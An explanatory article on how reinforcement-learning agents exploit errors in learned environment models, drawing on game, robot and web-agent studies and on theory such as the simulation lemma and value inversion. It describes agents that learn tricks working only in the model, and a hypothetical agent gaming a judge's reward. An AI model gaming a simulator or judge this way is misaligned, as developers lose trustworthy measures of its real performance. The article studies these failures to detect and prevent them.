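# How agents exploit errors in learned environment models during training

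## What does it mean for a policy to exploit a learned environment model?

Model exploitation is a failure that can occur when an AI agent trains in a learned model of its environment instead of the environment itself. The model contains errors, some of which make bad behaviour look successful. Because training rewards behaviour that looks successful, the agent can learn behaviour that scores very well in the model but fails in the environment itself. Control engineers encountered this problem in the 1990s, and it matters again because developers now train web-browsing agents inside language models that imitate websites.

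The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent receives an observation (a camera image, the angles of a robot's joints, a web page), takes an action, and receives the next observation. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose each action. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) explains that engineers would call this a "controller". In a web agent, the policy is usually a language model that takes in the page and writes the next click or keystroke. *Reward* is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent may receive it at every step or only at the end.

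Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, print the basic procedure as a short piece of code. Reset the environment. Compute an action from the policy and pass it to the environment, which gives back a new observation, a reward, and a flag for whether the episode is over. Add the reward to a running total, and repeat until the flag goes up. The sequence of actions and observations from one such run is a *rollout*, and the total at the end is its *return*. Chance plays a part, so the same policy collects different totals on different runs, and what training tries to raise is the average. (Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1 for each step. Nothing in this section depends on it.)

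An *environment model*, also called a world model or a dynamics model, is a learned predictor of what the environment will do after an action. Developers fit it to records of past interaction, which show the situation, the action taken and what came next. A *language-model simulator* is an environment model that is itself a language model and writes the next page, tool response or user reply as text. To train a policy inside a model, developers change a single line of the procedure so that the action goes to the model instead of the real environment, and the model supplies the next observation. Ha and Schmidhuber gave their model the same programming interface as the real game, so a policy could move from one to the other unchanged.

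After that change, a policy has two average returns. The *simulated return* is its average in the environment model, and the *real return* is its average in the real environment. Training raises the simulated return, but the developer wants a high real return.

People train agents in a learned model because real experience can be expensive or dangerous to collect. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists robotics, education and health care as fields where collecting it is expensive, and driving and health care as fields where it is dangerous. With a model, an agent can learn from much less real experience. In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) needed only 17.5 seconds of interaction with a physical cart and pendulum to train a controller that could swing the pendulum up and balance it. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019)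 needed 300,000 real steps on a simulated walking task called Ant to match the performance that a strong method without a model reached after 3 million.

Many actions on live websites also can't be undone. A shopping agent that learned by trial and error on real shops would place real orders, many of them wrong early in training, and reloading the page would not reverse a payment or retract a message to a seller. The agent would also have to wait for every page to load. A simulator can run as many copies of the shop as the hardware allows and reset each one to its starting state.

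### A worked example

Suppose an agent must buy a particular pair of headphones for no more than 80 dollars. The reward is 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, so the average return is the success rate. The numbers that follow are invented.

The agent can take two routes. On route A, it finds a seller whose price is under 80 dollars and makes an ordinary purchase. On route B, it picks a more expensive seller and enters an expired discount code. In the real shop, A succeeds 60% of the time and B succeeds 20% of the time, perhaps because a few sellers still honour old codes. But the simulator learned from pages where entering a code nearly always lowered the price, so it writes "discount applied" whether or not the code is still valid. In the simulator, A succeeds 55% of the time and B succeeds 90% of the time.

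Let p be the share of rollouts in which the policy takes route B. The simulated return is then 0.55 + 0.35p and the real return is 0.60 − 0.40p, so increasing p raises the simulated return but lowers the real one.

| Share of rollouts on route B | Simulated return | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 25% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Suppose the agent starts in the top row and rarely takes B. Out of 1,000 simulated rollouts, about 950 follow A, and about 520 of those succeed. The other 50 follow B, and 45 succeed. A common family of training methods compares each rollout with the average (here 0.57), then makes the actions in above-average rollouts more likely and the others less likely. Route A, at 0.55, is slightly below the average, so it becomes less likely. Route B, at 0.90, is far above it and becomes more likely. B is then more frequent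 in the next batch, which raises the average and puts A further below it. This continues until the agent enters the expired code nearly every time. The developer's chart shows success rising from 57% to 90%, while success in the real shop has dropped from 58% to 20%.

The simulator underestimated A's success rate throughout, but only by five percentage points. A developer who had tested the simulator on the untrained agent would have found simulated and real success rates about one point apart, and would have had good reason to trust it. The large error was already present, but in cases the untrained agent rarely encountered.

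This required two conditions. The policy had to try route B at least occasionally, because training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. The simulator's error also had to make route B look better than it was. If the simulator had instead wrongly refused valid codes, the agent would have learned not to use codes and might have missed some bargains, but no amount of training would have drawn it towards the error.

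### Prediction error, model exploitation and reward hacking

Every learned model has prediction error, whether or not anyone trains a policy in it. Developers measure this error by holding back some recorded interactions and comparing the model's predictions with what happened. The error alone may do no harm. If the simulator in the example gave route B a success rate of 50% instead of 90%, it would still be wrong about B by 30 points, six times its error on A. But training would settle on A, the right route, because the simulator gives A a success rate of 55%.

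A policy exploits a learned environment model when training raises its simulated return by steering it to where the model's errors work in its favour. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing such models with preference data, gives a similar definition, in which a policy optimised in an imperfect model can find transitions that the model misestimates and collect high returns that do not carry over to the true environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalises the idea as *value inversion*, where the policy with the higher value in the model has the lower value in the true environment.

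In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) accept that a policy's exploitation of a learned model can be seen as a kind of overfitting, but argue that the standard remedies, regularisation and cross-validation, are not enough. Those remedies help a model do well on situations drawn from the same source as its data, but policy training moves the agent to other situations.

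A single comparison of simulated and real return after training is therefore hard to interpret. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports such a comparison on a simulated task called Acrobot Swingup. Predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each, and the paper cautiously concludes that the policy may not be exploiting the model. That inference is reasonable when the gap is small, but a large gap is more ambiguous, because a model that overestimates all returns would produce one even for an untrained policy. A gap that widens during training points to exploitation. In the headphones example, the gap grows from about −0.01 to +0.70.

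In *reward hacking*, the agent exploits a flaw in how success is scored. Web agents often get their reward from a *judge*, a model that reads the rollout and decides whether the agent completed the task. If a judge passed any rollout whose last page contained the words "order confirmed", the agent could learn to get full reward by ordering the cheapest item in the shop. This would work in the real shop as well as in simulation, and every page in the rollout might be a perfect prediction of what the shop would show. In the discount-code case, the scoring rule is sound, because it counts buying the right headphones within budget as success, but the predicted page is false.

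*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* draws the line in the same place, building on a definition of reward hacking that Skalse and colleagues published in 2022. Reward hacking is defined by comparing two reward functions in a fixed environment, and model exploitation by comparing two sets of predictions about what follows an action, with the reward function fixed. For any case of model exploitation, one can construct a faulty reward function that would reverse the ranking of the same two policies in the true environment. However, some cases of reward hacking have no counterpart in model exploitation. If reward depends only on which button the agent presses, and the policies being compared press their buttons regardless of the situation, a bad reward function can still mislead training, but wrong predictions about what happens next can't, because they don't affect the total reward.

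Prediction errors and scoring errors can be hard to separate, because many environment models predict the reward along with the next state. Janner and colleagues' model does this, while *RENEW* deals only with dynamics. Ibarz and colleagues, writing about robots that plan with learned video models, mention the two problems together, noting that a planner can exploit inaccuracies in the model and in the reward function. A rough test is to replay the agent's actions in the real environment and score the result by hand. If the discount is never applied, the predictions were wrong. If everything happens as simulated and the agent still ends up with the wrong headphones, the scoring was wrong. This distinction matters for repairs, because better data about expired codes won't correct a judge's scoring errors.

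A policy can exploit errors in a learned model without intending to. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy in a learned copy of a Doom level, using an evolutionary search that needs only the final score of each attempt. The search kept parameter settings that scored well, and some of them scored well because the model was wrong. Neither the search nor the policy, a linear function with 1,088 parameters, could plan to deceive anyone, although they call their section on the subject "Cheating the World Model" and liken the agent to a player who finds a trick for unlimited lives. A capable language model might conceivably exploit such errors knowingly, but the shopping agent above would drift to route B whether or not it knew it was in a simulator.

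### Where the term comes from

This failure was described before it had a name. Schneider's 1996 paper, *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, describes a controller for a cart with a pole balanced on top. He fitted a model to 50 data points, computed the best policy assuming the model was correct, and found that it could bring the cart home safely from a distance of 12 units but crashed from further out. He concluded that the best path according to the model strayed far from the region the data covered. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites the paper as an early use of "exploit" in the modern sense. That seems doubtful, since Schneider uses the word, in both the title and the text, to mean making good use of the model's uncertainty estimates.

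Deisenroth and Rasmussen, citing Schneider among others, used "model bias" to mean a method's built-in assumption that the learned model resembles the real environment closely enough. They objected to acting on a single best guess because, once a rollout leaves the training data, the predictions are "essentially arbitrary, but they are claimed with full confidence". The term describes a problem with the model and the engineer's trust in it, and has little to do with the policy.

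Kurutach and colleagues equated their problem with the older "model bias", but their description focused on the policy, which "tends to exploit regions where insufficient data is available" and benefits from the model's errors there. A month later, Ha and Schmidhuber wrote of a model "exploitable by the controller" and of an "adversarial policy" that looks good under the model and fails in the actual environment. In 2019, Janner and colleagues put "model exploitation" in quotation marks and credited several recent works, including Kurutach and colleagues', with raising it as a primary challenge for the field. They reported, with some surprise, that they had found little sign of it in their own method, which keeps its simulated rollouts short. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no single origin for the phrase and dates its spread to the years after the papers by Ha and Schmidhuber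 and by Janner and colleagues.

Related fields use other names for much the same thing. "Planner overfitting", in use since about 2015, refers to a planner that finds spurious shortcuts in a learned model. Roboticists use the term "sim-to-real gap" when a controller trained in simulation fails on the physical machine. This term is broader because it also covers hand-written simulators.

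## What happened when agents trained inside learned models of games and robots?

PILCO was an early attempt to train a controller in a learned model without trusting the model too much. Deisenroth and Rasmussen, who used it to teach a controller to balance a pendulum, blamed the failures of earlier methods on model bias. They therefore attached to every prediction a measure of its uncertainty due to limited data, and carried that measure through the whole calculation.

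### How PILCO carried uncertainty forward

PILCO's environment model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a range of plausible curves to the data instead of a single one. Each prediction therefore has a mean and a variance. The variance is small near recorded data, where the plausible curves agree, and grows further away as they diverge.

A controller's score depends on a whole attempt, but after one predicted step the state is uncertain. PILCO starts with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over the state of the cart and pendulum. It calculates which actions the controller would take across that distribution, then passes the states and actions through the Gaussian process to get a distribution over the next state. The shape of that distribution can be complicated, so PILCO replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, and repeats the calculation from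 there. Uncertainty about the first step widens the prediction for the second, and so on to the end of the attempt. PILCO then adjusts the controller to lower the expected cost, averaged over all these distributions. It runs the new controller on the real machine, adds the recordings to its data and refits the model.

An example with invented numbers shows why the averaging matters. Suppose the cost is 0 when the pendulum is upright and close to 1 when it is far from upright. Controller X stays near the data and leaves the pendulum slightly tilted, at a cost of 0.2. Controller Y moves away from the data. The model's best guess is that Y leaves the pendulum exactly upright, but the predicted distribution is so wide that 70% of it lies far from upright. A method that uses only the best guess gives Y a cost of 0 and selects it. PILCO averages the cost over the whole distribution, which gives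 Y a cost of about 0.7, so it selects X.

Ha and Schmidhuber judged that Bayesian models like PILCO's help "to some extent" but do not fully solve the problem. They also noted that Gaussian processes require too much computation with large amounts of high-dimensional data such as video. The repeated use of a single Gaussian is another limitation, because one bell curve cannot accurately represent two distinct outcomes, such as a game monster either throwing a fireball or holding still, when it is centred between them.

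### The Doom experiment

Ha and Schmidhuber used a Doom scenario called Take Cover, in which monsters across the room shoot fireballs and the player can step left, step right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 time steps over 100 consecutive attempts.

To build the environment model, the researchers first recorded 10,000 games played by a policy that moved at random. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame into 64 numbers and can roughly redraw the frame from them. Finally, they trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. This network used the current 64 numbers, the action and its memory to predict the next 64 numbers and the probability that the player would die. The simulated game ended when that probability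 passed 50%.

The recurrent network output a mixture of five bell curves, and the simulator drew the next frame's numbers from this mixture at random. Separate curves can represent separate events, such as a monster firing or not firing.

The evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, tuned the controller's 1,088 weights entirely inside this model, with no training in the real game. Each generation had 64 controllers, and each controller's fitness was its average survival time over 16 games with different random seeds. The algorithm then sampled the next generation from around the weights that had done best.

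In early runs, the search found controllers whose movements kept the monsters from ever firing during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. These tricks don't work in the real game. The recordings came from a random player, which probably made such errors more likely. A random player survives for about 210 steps on average, so the network had few examples of players who stay alive for most of a minute, which is the behavior the search selected for.

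Ha and Schmidhuber also blamed the controller's inputs. The controller received the 64 numbers for the current frame and the recurrent network's entire hidden state, which in the Doom model was another 1,024 numbers. Ha and Schmidhuber compared this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory instead of just the screen. The hidden state helps determine what the model predicts next, including whether a fireball appears, and the agent's actions affect the hidden state in turn. The controller can therefore respond to patterns that come before a fireball in the model, even if nothing on the screen corresponds to them, and move so that the model doesn't predict one.

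This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it by training a Doom controller without the hidden state. It does make that comparison in a car-racing game, where controllers trained in the real environment scored an average of 632 without the hidden state and 906 with it. Removing the hidden state might therefore make a model harder to exploit, but it would also take away information that a good policy needs.

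### Adding randomness to the model

Their remedy was to make the simulated game less predictable. A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the simulator draws from the mixture. At a temperature of 1 it draws from the mixture as the network learned it. Lower values make the likeliest outcome dominate, and higher values make unlikely outcomes more common. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and then ran them in the real game, with these results (mean and standard deviation, in time steps survived):

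| Temperature | Simulated return | Real return | Simulated minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | +1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | +1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | n/a | 210 ± 108 | n/a |
| Best entry on the public leaderboard | n/a | 820 ± 58 | n/a |

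At the two lowest temperatures, the agent survives almost to the time limit in the model but does slightly worse than a random player in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters fail to shoot no matter what the agent does, because the simulator never reaches the part of the mixture in which fireballs form. An untrained agent would also have scored close to 2,100 in the model, so the controller had no need to search for the model's errors. It learned nothing about dodging because there were no fireballs to dodge. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of model exploitation than this gap in scores, because the agent's own movements made them vanish.

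Raising the temperature helped in at least two ways. It brought the fireballs back, so the agent had to dodge to survive. It also made tricks unreliable, because a sequence of movements that extinguishes a fireball only works if the model responds in a particular way, and with more random draws it often doesn't. The search ranked controllers by their average score over 16 games, so a trick that worked occasionally raised a controller's average less than a general habit of dodging. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in the real game than in training.

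Too much randomness hurts training because it also weakens the connection between good play and survival. Fireballs swerve unpredictably and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason, which gives the search less useful feedback. At a temperature of 1.30, the real return fell to 753, barely above the threshold for solving the task. Returns also varied much less from game to game, and Ha and Schmidhuber describe the agent's strategy as less risky.

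The simulated return is highest at a temperature of 0.10, where the real return is lowest, so it would not have helped in choosing the temperature. The paper treats temperature as a setting to tune, but a developer could only have found the best value, 1.15, by running the trained controllers in the real game. The standard deviations describe variation between games, not between training runs. With 100 games per controller, the difference between 868 and 1,092 is unlikely to be due to chance in testing, but another training run at each temperature might have produced a different order.

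### A small gap on Acrobot

The small gap that *Dream-MPC* measured on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which a two-jointed arm must swing itself upright, came from using a model very differently than in Doom. The Doom controller had to run inside the model for up to 2,100 steps without any contact with the real game. *Dream-MPC* uses its model to plan. At each time step, it generates five candidate action sequences from a learned policy, predicts three steps ahead, adjusts each sequence to raise its predicted return, and carries out only the first action of the best one. It then observes the result and plans again.

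The paper attributes the small gap to this short horizon and to replanning at every step. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a false prediction can mislead the planner for three steps before a real observation replaces it. That leaves little room for a long chain of moves that works only in the model.

The planning objective, which subtracts a penalty where several learned estimates of future reward disagree, could also have contributed, as could training the model on data gathered by a competent agent instead of a random one. The measurement does not separate these effects. It also covers only one task, while the paper's main experiments cover 24, and the "actual" returns come from a physics simulator, not a physical machine. Even a short horizon leaves room for error, because the planner relies on a learned estimate of all the reward after the third step. The paper cites recent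 evidence that TD-MPC2, one of the methods it builds on, overestimates this reward.

### Robots trained in video models

Since 2025, several groups have trained robot policies by reinforcement learning inside video models. The policies are usually *vision-language-action models*, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The video model serves as the environment and generates the next frames from those movements. A classifier or a judge supplies the reward.

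*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes the robot case most like Doom's vanishing fireballs. A Unitree G1 humanoid had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. In the learned model, the policy learned to just move its hand into a lifting pose, which made the box teleport into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the physical robot, recorded what happened, and used the recordings to correct the model.

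In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked a policy's success during training, both in a learned video model and in LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks in a physics simulator that stood in for the real environment. The policy had first learned from one demonstration per task. They recorded 1,500 of its attempts, trained the video model on them, and then improved the policy inside that model. Success in the video model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. After they recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy and retrained the model on them, the two success rates came closer together.

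This widening gap points to model exploitation. Jiang and colleagues explain that as the policy changed, it took actions that were rare in the original recordings, and the model's predictions for those actions were too optimistic. In one of their illustrations, the video model shows a successful grasp where the real attempt fails. They plot the gap as curves but give no figures for its size.

The policy still improved. On the two groups of tasks where they ran this comparison, the starting policy succeeded 50.0% of the time. Training in a model that never received new recordings raised this to 75.8%, and the full method, with the retrained model, reached 82.5%. Training in the early model therefore helped considerably, even though the model's errors favoured the policy. In Doom at low temperature, by contrast, training left the agent no better than a random player.

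Jiang and colleagues also tested physical robots, with 30 attempts at each task. Average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm, and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise AgileX Piper arm. An earlier method called WMPO, which uses its video model as a fixed simulator, reached 64.5% on the Franka and 18.9% on the Piper. They interpret WMPO's small gain on the Piper as a sign that the policy remained vulnerable to the model's errors. But WMPO also used a smaller video model that had done worse on their tests of image quality, so the small gain may instead reflect poorer training data. The comparison omits success rates inside the video models for these same tasks, which would help to decide between the two explanations.

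In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) found even larger gains on physical hardware. They trained a policy in a video model for up to 40 steps at a time, with GPT-4o as the judge, and tested it on a WidowX arm with 50 attempts per task. The success rate rose from 4% to 72% for putting an eggplant into a blue sink, from 8% to 78% for putting it into a yellow basket, and from 40% to 58% for opening a drawer. It stayed at 62% for closing a drawer. The policy also beat one trained in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator, on three of the four tasks, even though SIMPLER included digital copies of the test scenes.

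These results show that training in a flawed video model can transfer to a real robot, but they can't be used to measure how much simulated success overstated real success. Sharma and colleagues report a rise from 58% to 74% inside the video model, but on different tasks from those they ran on the arm. They warn that policies may exploit "hallucinated physics" and recommend rigorous safety checks before deploying them where failure would be dangerous.

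*PrimeSim* (2026) does make a like-for-like comparison, and it found only a small gap between the learned model's estimate of the policy's success and the policy's success in the LIBERO physics simulator. Over 200 training steps inside the model, the estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%, while success in the simulator rose from 61.7% to 73.2%. The estimate was therefore 1.6 points too low at the start and 1.3 points too low at the end. The paper deliberately kept training short, though, and a policy that has not found a model's errors after 200 steps may find them later.

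In other models, errors can affect training within 200 steps. *HaWMPO* (2026) also trained policies on LIBERO for 200 steps with a fixed video model, but lowered the reward for rollouts that appeared hallucinated. Its policies averaged 63.7% success, against 56.8% for WMPO under the same protocol. This evidence is indirect because it compares the two methods' final success rates rather than simulated and real success. Still, it suggests that the close agreement in *PrimeSim* depends on the particular model and task.

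Many robotics papers instead compare a video model with reality using policies that have not trained in it. *WoVR+* (2026) tested two policies on each of three tasks, with 120 attempts in the model and 120 on the real robot for each pairing of policy and task. Success rates in the model and on the robot had a correlation of 0.97. This comparison is useful for ranking existing policies, but it was made before any reinforcement learning, when even the simulator in the headphones example looked accurate. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends checking both how realistic a learned environment looks and whether it avoids exploitable hallucinations while a policy trains in it.

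Tests on fixed policies can still show whether a model tends to overstate or understate success. *DreamTrue* (2026) fed 240 recorded action sequences from four policies to several video models and compared the outcomes with a physics simulator. The baseline models tended to generate a completed task after a failed grasp, so they overstated success most for the weakest policies. According to the paper's fitted line, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed about 91%. A policy trained in one of these baseline models would sometimes receive full reward for a missed grasp.

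## Why does training find the errors, and would a more accurate model prevent it?

Training favours policies with high simulated returns. A policy can score well because it is good or because the environment model overestimates its return, so the favoured policies tend to be overestimated more than the rest. This happens even when the model's errors are not biased towards any particular policy.

Suppose a developer has 100 policies that each succeed 30% of the time in the real environment, and uses a learned model to estimate their success rates. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Most of the estimates fall between 20% and 40%, but the highest will be about 55% on average. A developer who picks that policy expects a 55% success rate and gets 30%. The highest estimate averages about 45%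 with 10 policies and about 62% with 1,000, so searching more policies raises the chosen policy's estimated success rate without raising its real one.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this holds for decisions in general. Anyone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

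The effect is weaker when the policies differ more in true quality. If one of the 100 policies succeeds 80% of the time and the rest 30%, the developer will almost always pick the best one, and the estimate of its success rate will be about right. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports the same pattern in simulations, with the expected disappointment shrinking as the true values move apart. But if the best policy succeeds only 50% of the time and the rest still 30%, the developer will pick it only about a third of the time, because the luckiest of the other 99 usually looks better.

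### How gradient training differs from picking a winner

Each update in reinforcement learning changes the policy slightly, so successive policies visit mostly the same situations and share mostly the same errors. A thousand updates therefore offer far fewer independent chances of a lucky overestimate than choosing the best of 1,000 unrelated policies, and the figure of 62% would be a poor guide to the result.

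However, training also has an advantage over random draws, because it follows a slope. Write the simulated return of a policy π as its real return plus the model's error about it:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + E(π)

The *gradient* of a return is the direction of change in the policy that raises it fastest. The gradient of the simulated return is the sum of the gradients of the real return and the error, and each update uses only this sum. In the headphones example, increasing p, the share of rollouts that use an expired code, lowers the real return at a rate of 0.40 but raises the error at a rate of 0.75. The simulated return therefore rises at a rate of 0.35, and training increases p.

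More simulated rollouts would average out the luck of individual attempts in the example of the 100 policies, but they would not correct the simulator's mistake about expired codes. The model's errors also grow as the policy moves away from the recorded data, as Schneider found with his cart and pole.

This helps explain why real performance often improves before it deteriorates. Early in training, many changes to the agent's behavior help in both the model and reality, such as learning to open the right page. Once the agent has made those changes, more of the remaining gain in simulated return can come from exploiting the model's error. Researchers have seen this pattern when agents train on a *proxy reward*, an imperfect stand-in for the reward the designer wants. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that the true reward commonly rises and then falls as training raises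 the proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising.

One response is to stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a point at which to stop before the true reward can fall, provided the designer can limit how far the proxy and the true reward point in different directions. Stopping there may mean missing further gains in the true reward. The calculation also depends on the geometry of reward functions, which transition probabilities don't share, so a developer can't apply it directly to an environment model.

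### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration, bounds the difference between a policy's simulated and real returns. The bound depends on three quantities.

The discount factor γ multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γ^t. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the agent's total discounted return can't exceed h = 1/(1 − γ), called the *effective horizon*. A discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps.

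The per-step error, δ, is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the model's probabilities for the next state and the real ones. If the real shop accepts an expired code 20% of the time and the simulator accepts it 90% of the time, the simulator has misplaced 70% of the probability, so the error for that action is 0.7. For simplicity, we assume the model predicts rewards correctly.

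In these terms, the original lemma limits the gap between the two returns to

δh(h − 1)

and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reduce the limit to

δh(h − 1) / (1 + δ(h − 1)).

When the error is small, both limits grow roughly with the square of the horizon. A longer horizon gives the model more steps at which to make a mistake, and each mistake can affect more later rewards.

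The older version overcounts because it assumes that a new share δ of the probability can go wrong at every step, even in rollouts that have already gone wrong. With an error of 1% per step, that adds up to 100% after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the model's distribution still overlaps with the real one. Each step preserves at least 99% of the remaining overlap, so at least 0.99^100, or about 37%, is left after 100 steps.

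| Effective horizon (and highest possible return) | Worst per-step error δ | Original limit on the gap | Tight limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 990 | 91 |

The original limit of 990 is useless because no return can exceed 100. The tight limit always stays below the maximum, but a limit of 91 out of 100 still guarantees little.

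Lobel and Parr prove that the limit cannot be lowered further without extra assumptions. Their example has two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives none. In one version of the environment, the agent stays in the rewarding state forever. In the other, it moves to the unrewarding state with probability δ at each step and never returns. The difference in return between the two versions exactly equals the limit. A simulator that left out a small chance of being permanently locked out of an account would have this kind of error.

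The calculation is simpler for a shopping agent, which usually gets a single reward at the end. By the same overlap argument, its simulated and real success rates can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^T in a task of T steps, where δ is the error per step. For 20 steps, this limit is 18 percentage points if the error is 1% per step and 64 points if it is 5%.

These limits apply to one policy run in two environments. A developer also wants to know how much worse a policy trained in the model will be than the best policy for the real environment. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the limit, because the model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the policy that training selects, each by as much as the limit. In the headphones example, the simulator underestimates route A by 0.05 and overestimates route B by 0.70, so the loss can be at most 0.75, and it is actually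 0.40.

A sufficiently accurate model therefore prevents large losses, but the required accuracy is hard to achieve when the horizon is long. This is one reason Janner and colleagues, who derive their own return bound, keep simulated rollouts short.

### Shorter horizons for poorer models

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that planning less far ahead can produce a better policy when the model is learned from limited data. The paper distinguishes the horizon used to score the finished policy from the horizon the agent uses to plan in the model. Its upper bound on the agent's loss has two parts. The first is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which equals the difference between the two horizons when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The second comes from the model's errors, and it grows at least with the square of the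 planning horizon and shrinks with the square root of the number of observations per action. The best planning horizon is therefore usually intermediate, and it moves towards the full horizon as data increases.

If an agent maximizes only its next reward, and no two actions tie, then just one policy can be optimal, whatever the model predicts about later states. As the horizon grows, differences between models matter more, so more policies are optimal under some possible model. In an environment with 10 states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 fixed policies can become optimal if the horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon therefore leaves fewer candidate policies to select from.

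To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of that size and fitted models to between 5 and 50 short recordings of random behaviour. They scored the policies with a discount factor of 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data but on average stayed below 0.65, an effective horizon of fewer than three steps.

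The best horizon in practice is probably longer than that result suggests. Random environments give rewards everywhere and move the agent around quickly, so a short-sighted policy misses little. But a shopping agent rewarded only for the right purchase would see no reward within three steps of the home page.

### Why an imperfect model gets some rankings wrong

The simulation lemma limits the size of the model's errors about returns. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks whether a model with errors can at least rank policies in the right order. Its Definition 1 fixes the task, including the reward, and takes two sets of transition probabilities and a set of policies. The two are *exploitable* if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

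J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π).

This is a value inversion. The definition sets aside the question of whether any training method would ever move from π to π′.

The paper's main theorem excludes two special cases. A model is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same return, and *equivalent* to the real environment if it ranks every pair of policies the same way, ties included. A model with the wrong transition probabilities can still be equivalent. The theorem also requires the policy set to contain at least one policy along with all policies whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to that policy's. Corollary 1 states that on any such set, every pair of transition models that is neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable.

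Suppose a shopping agent can compare more sellers or read more reviews. In the real shop, one extra unit of comparing raises the return by 3 and one extra unit of reading raises it by 1, so the gradient is (3, 1). In the simulator, the gradient is (3, 2). The simulator correctly rewards both habits but overstates the gain from reading. If the agent compares one unit less and reads two units more, its simulated return rises by 1 (−3 + 4), but its real return falls by 1 (−3 + 2). The policies before and after this change therefore form a value inversion.

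Such a trade exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions. It disappears only if the simulator gets the ratio of the two gains exactly right, for instance with gains of 6 and 2. The paper proves that if the gradients point in the same direction throughout even a small region of policy space, the model ranks all policies correctly. Agreement in a small region extends to the whole space because a return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities.

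The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. By definition, a model that isn't equivalent must get at least one comparison wrong, either by reversing it or by creating or breaking a tie. The theorem rules out a model that treats some different policies as equal but never reverses a pair. It does not calculate how rare equivalent models are, but equivalence requires the exchange rates to match at every policy, which would be very unlikely for a model fitted to data.

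By Corollary 2, the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best return, and to the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state, because both sets leave room for small changes to a policy. Inversions are therefore not limited to the clumsy policies that training soon leaves behind.

If two policies are both within 0.01 of the best *real* return, choosing the worse one reduces the real return by at most 0.01. But training finds policies close to the best *simulated* return, and their real returns can be far apart.

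### How this relates to reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues had already proved the corresponding result for reward functions, which the theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes as a special case. Their proof relies on the return being a weighted sum of rewards: the reward for each action in each state is multiplied by the expected number of times the policy takes it, with later visits discounted. Doubling the rewards therefore doubles the return. Changing the environment model changes the expected visits, so the return no longer changes in proportion, and the new theorem needed a different proof.

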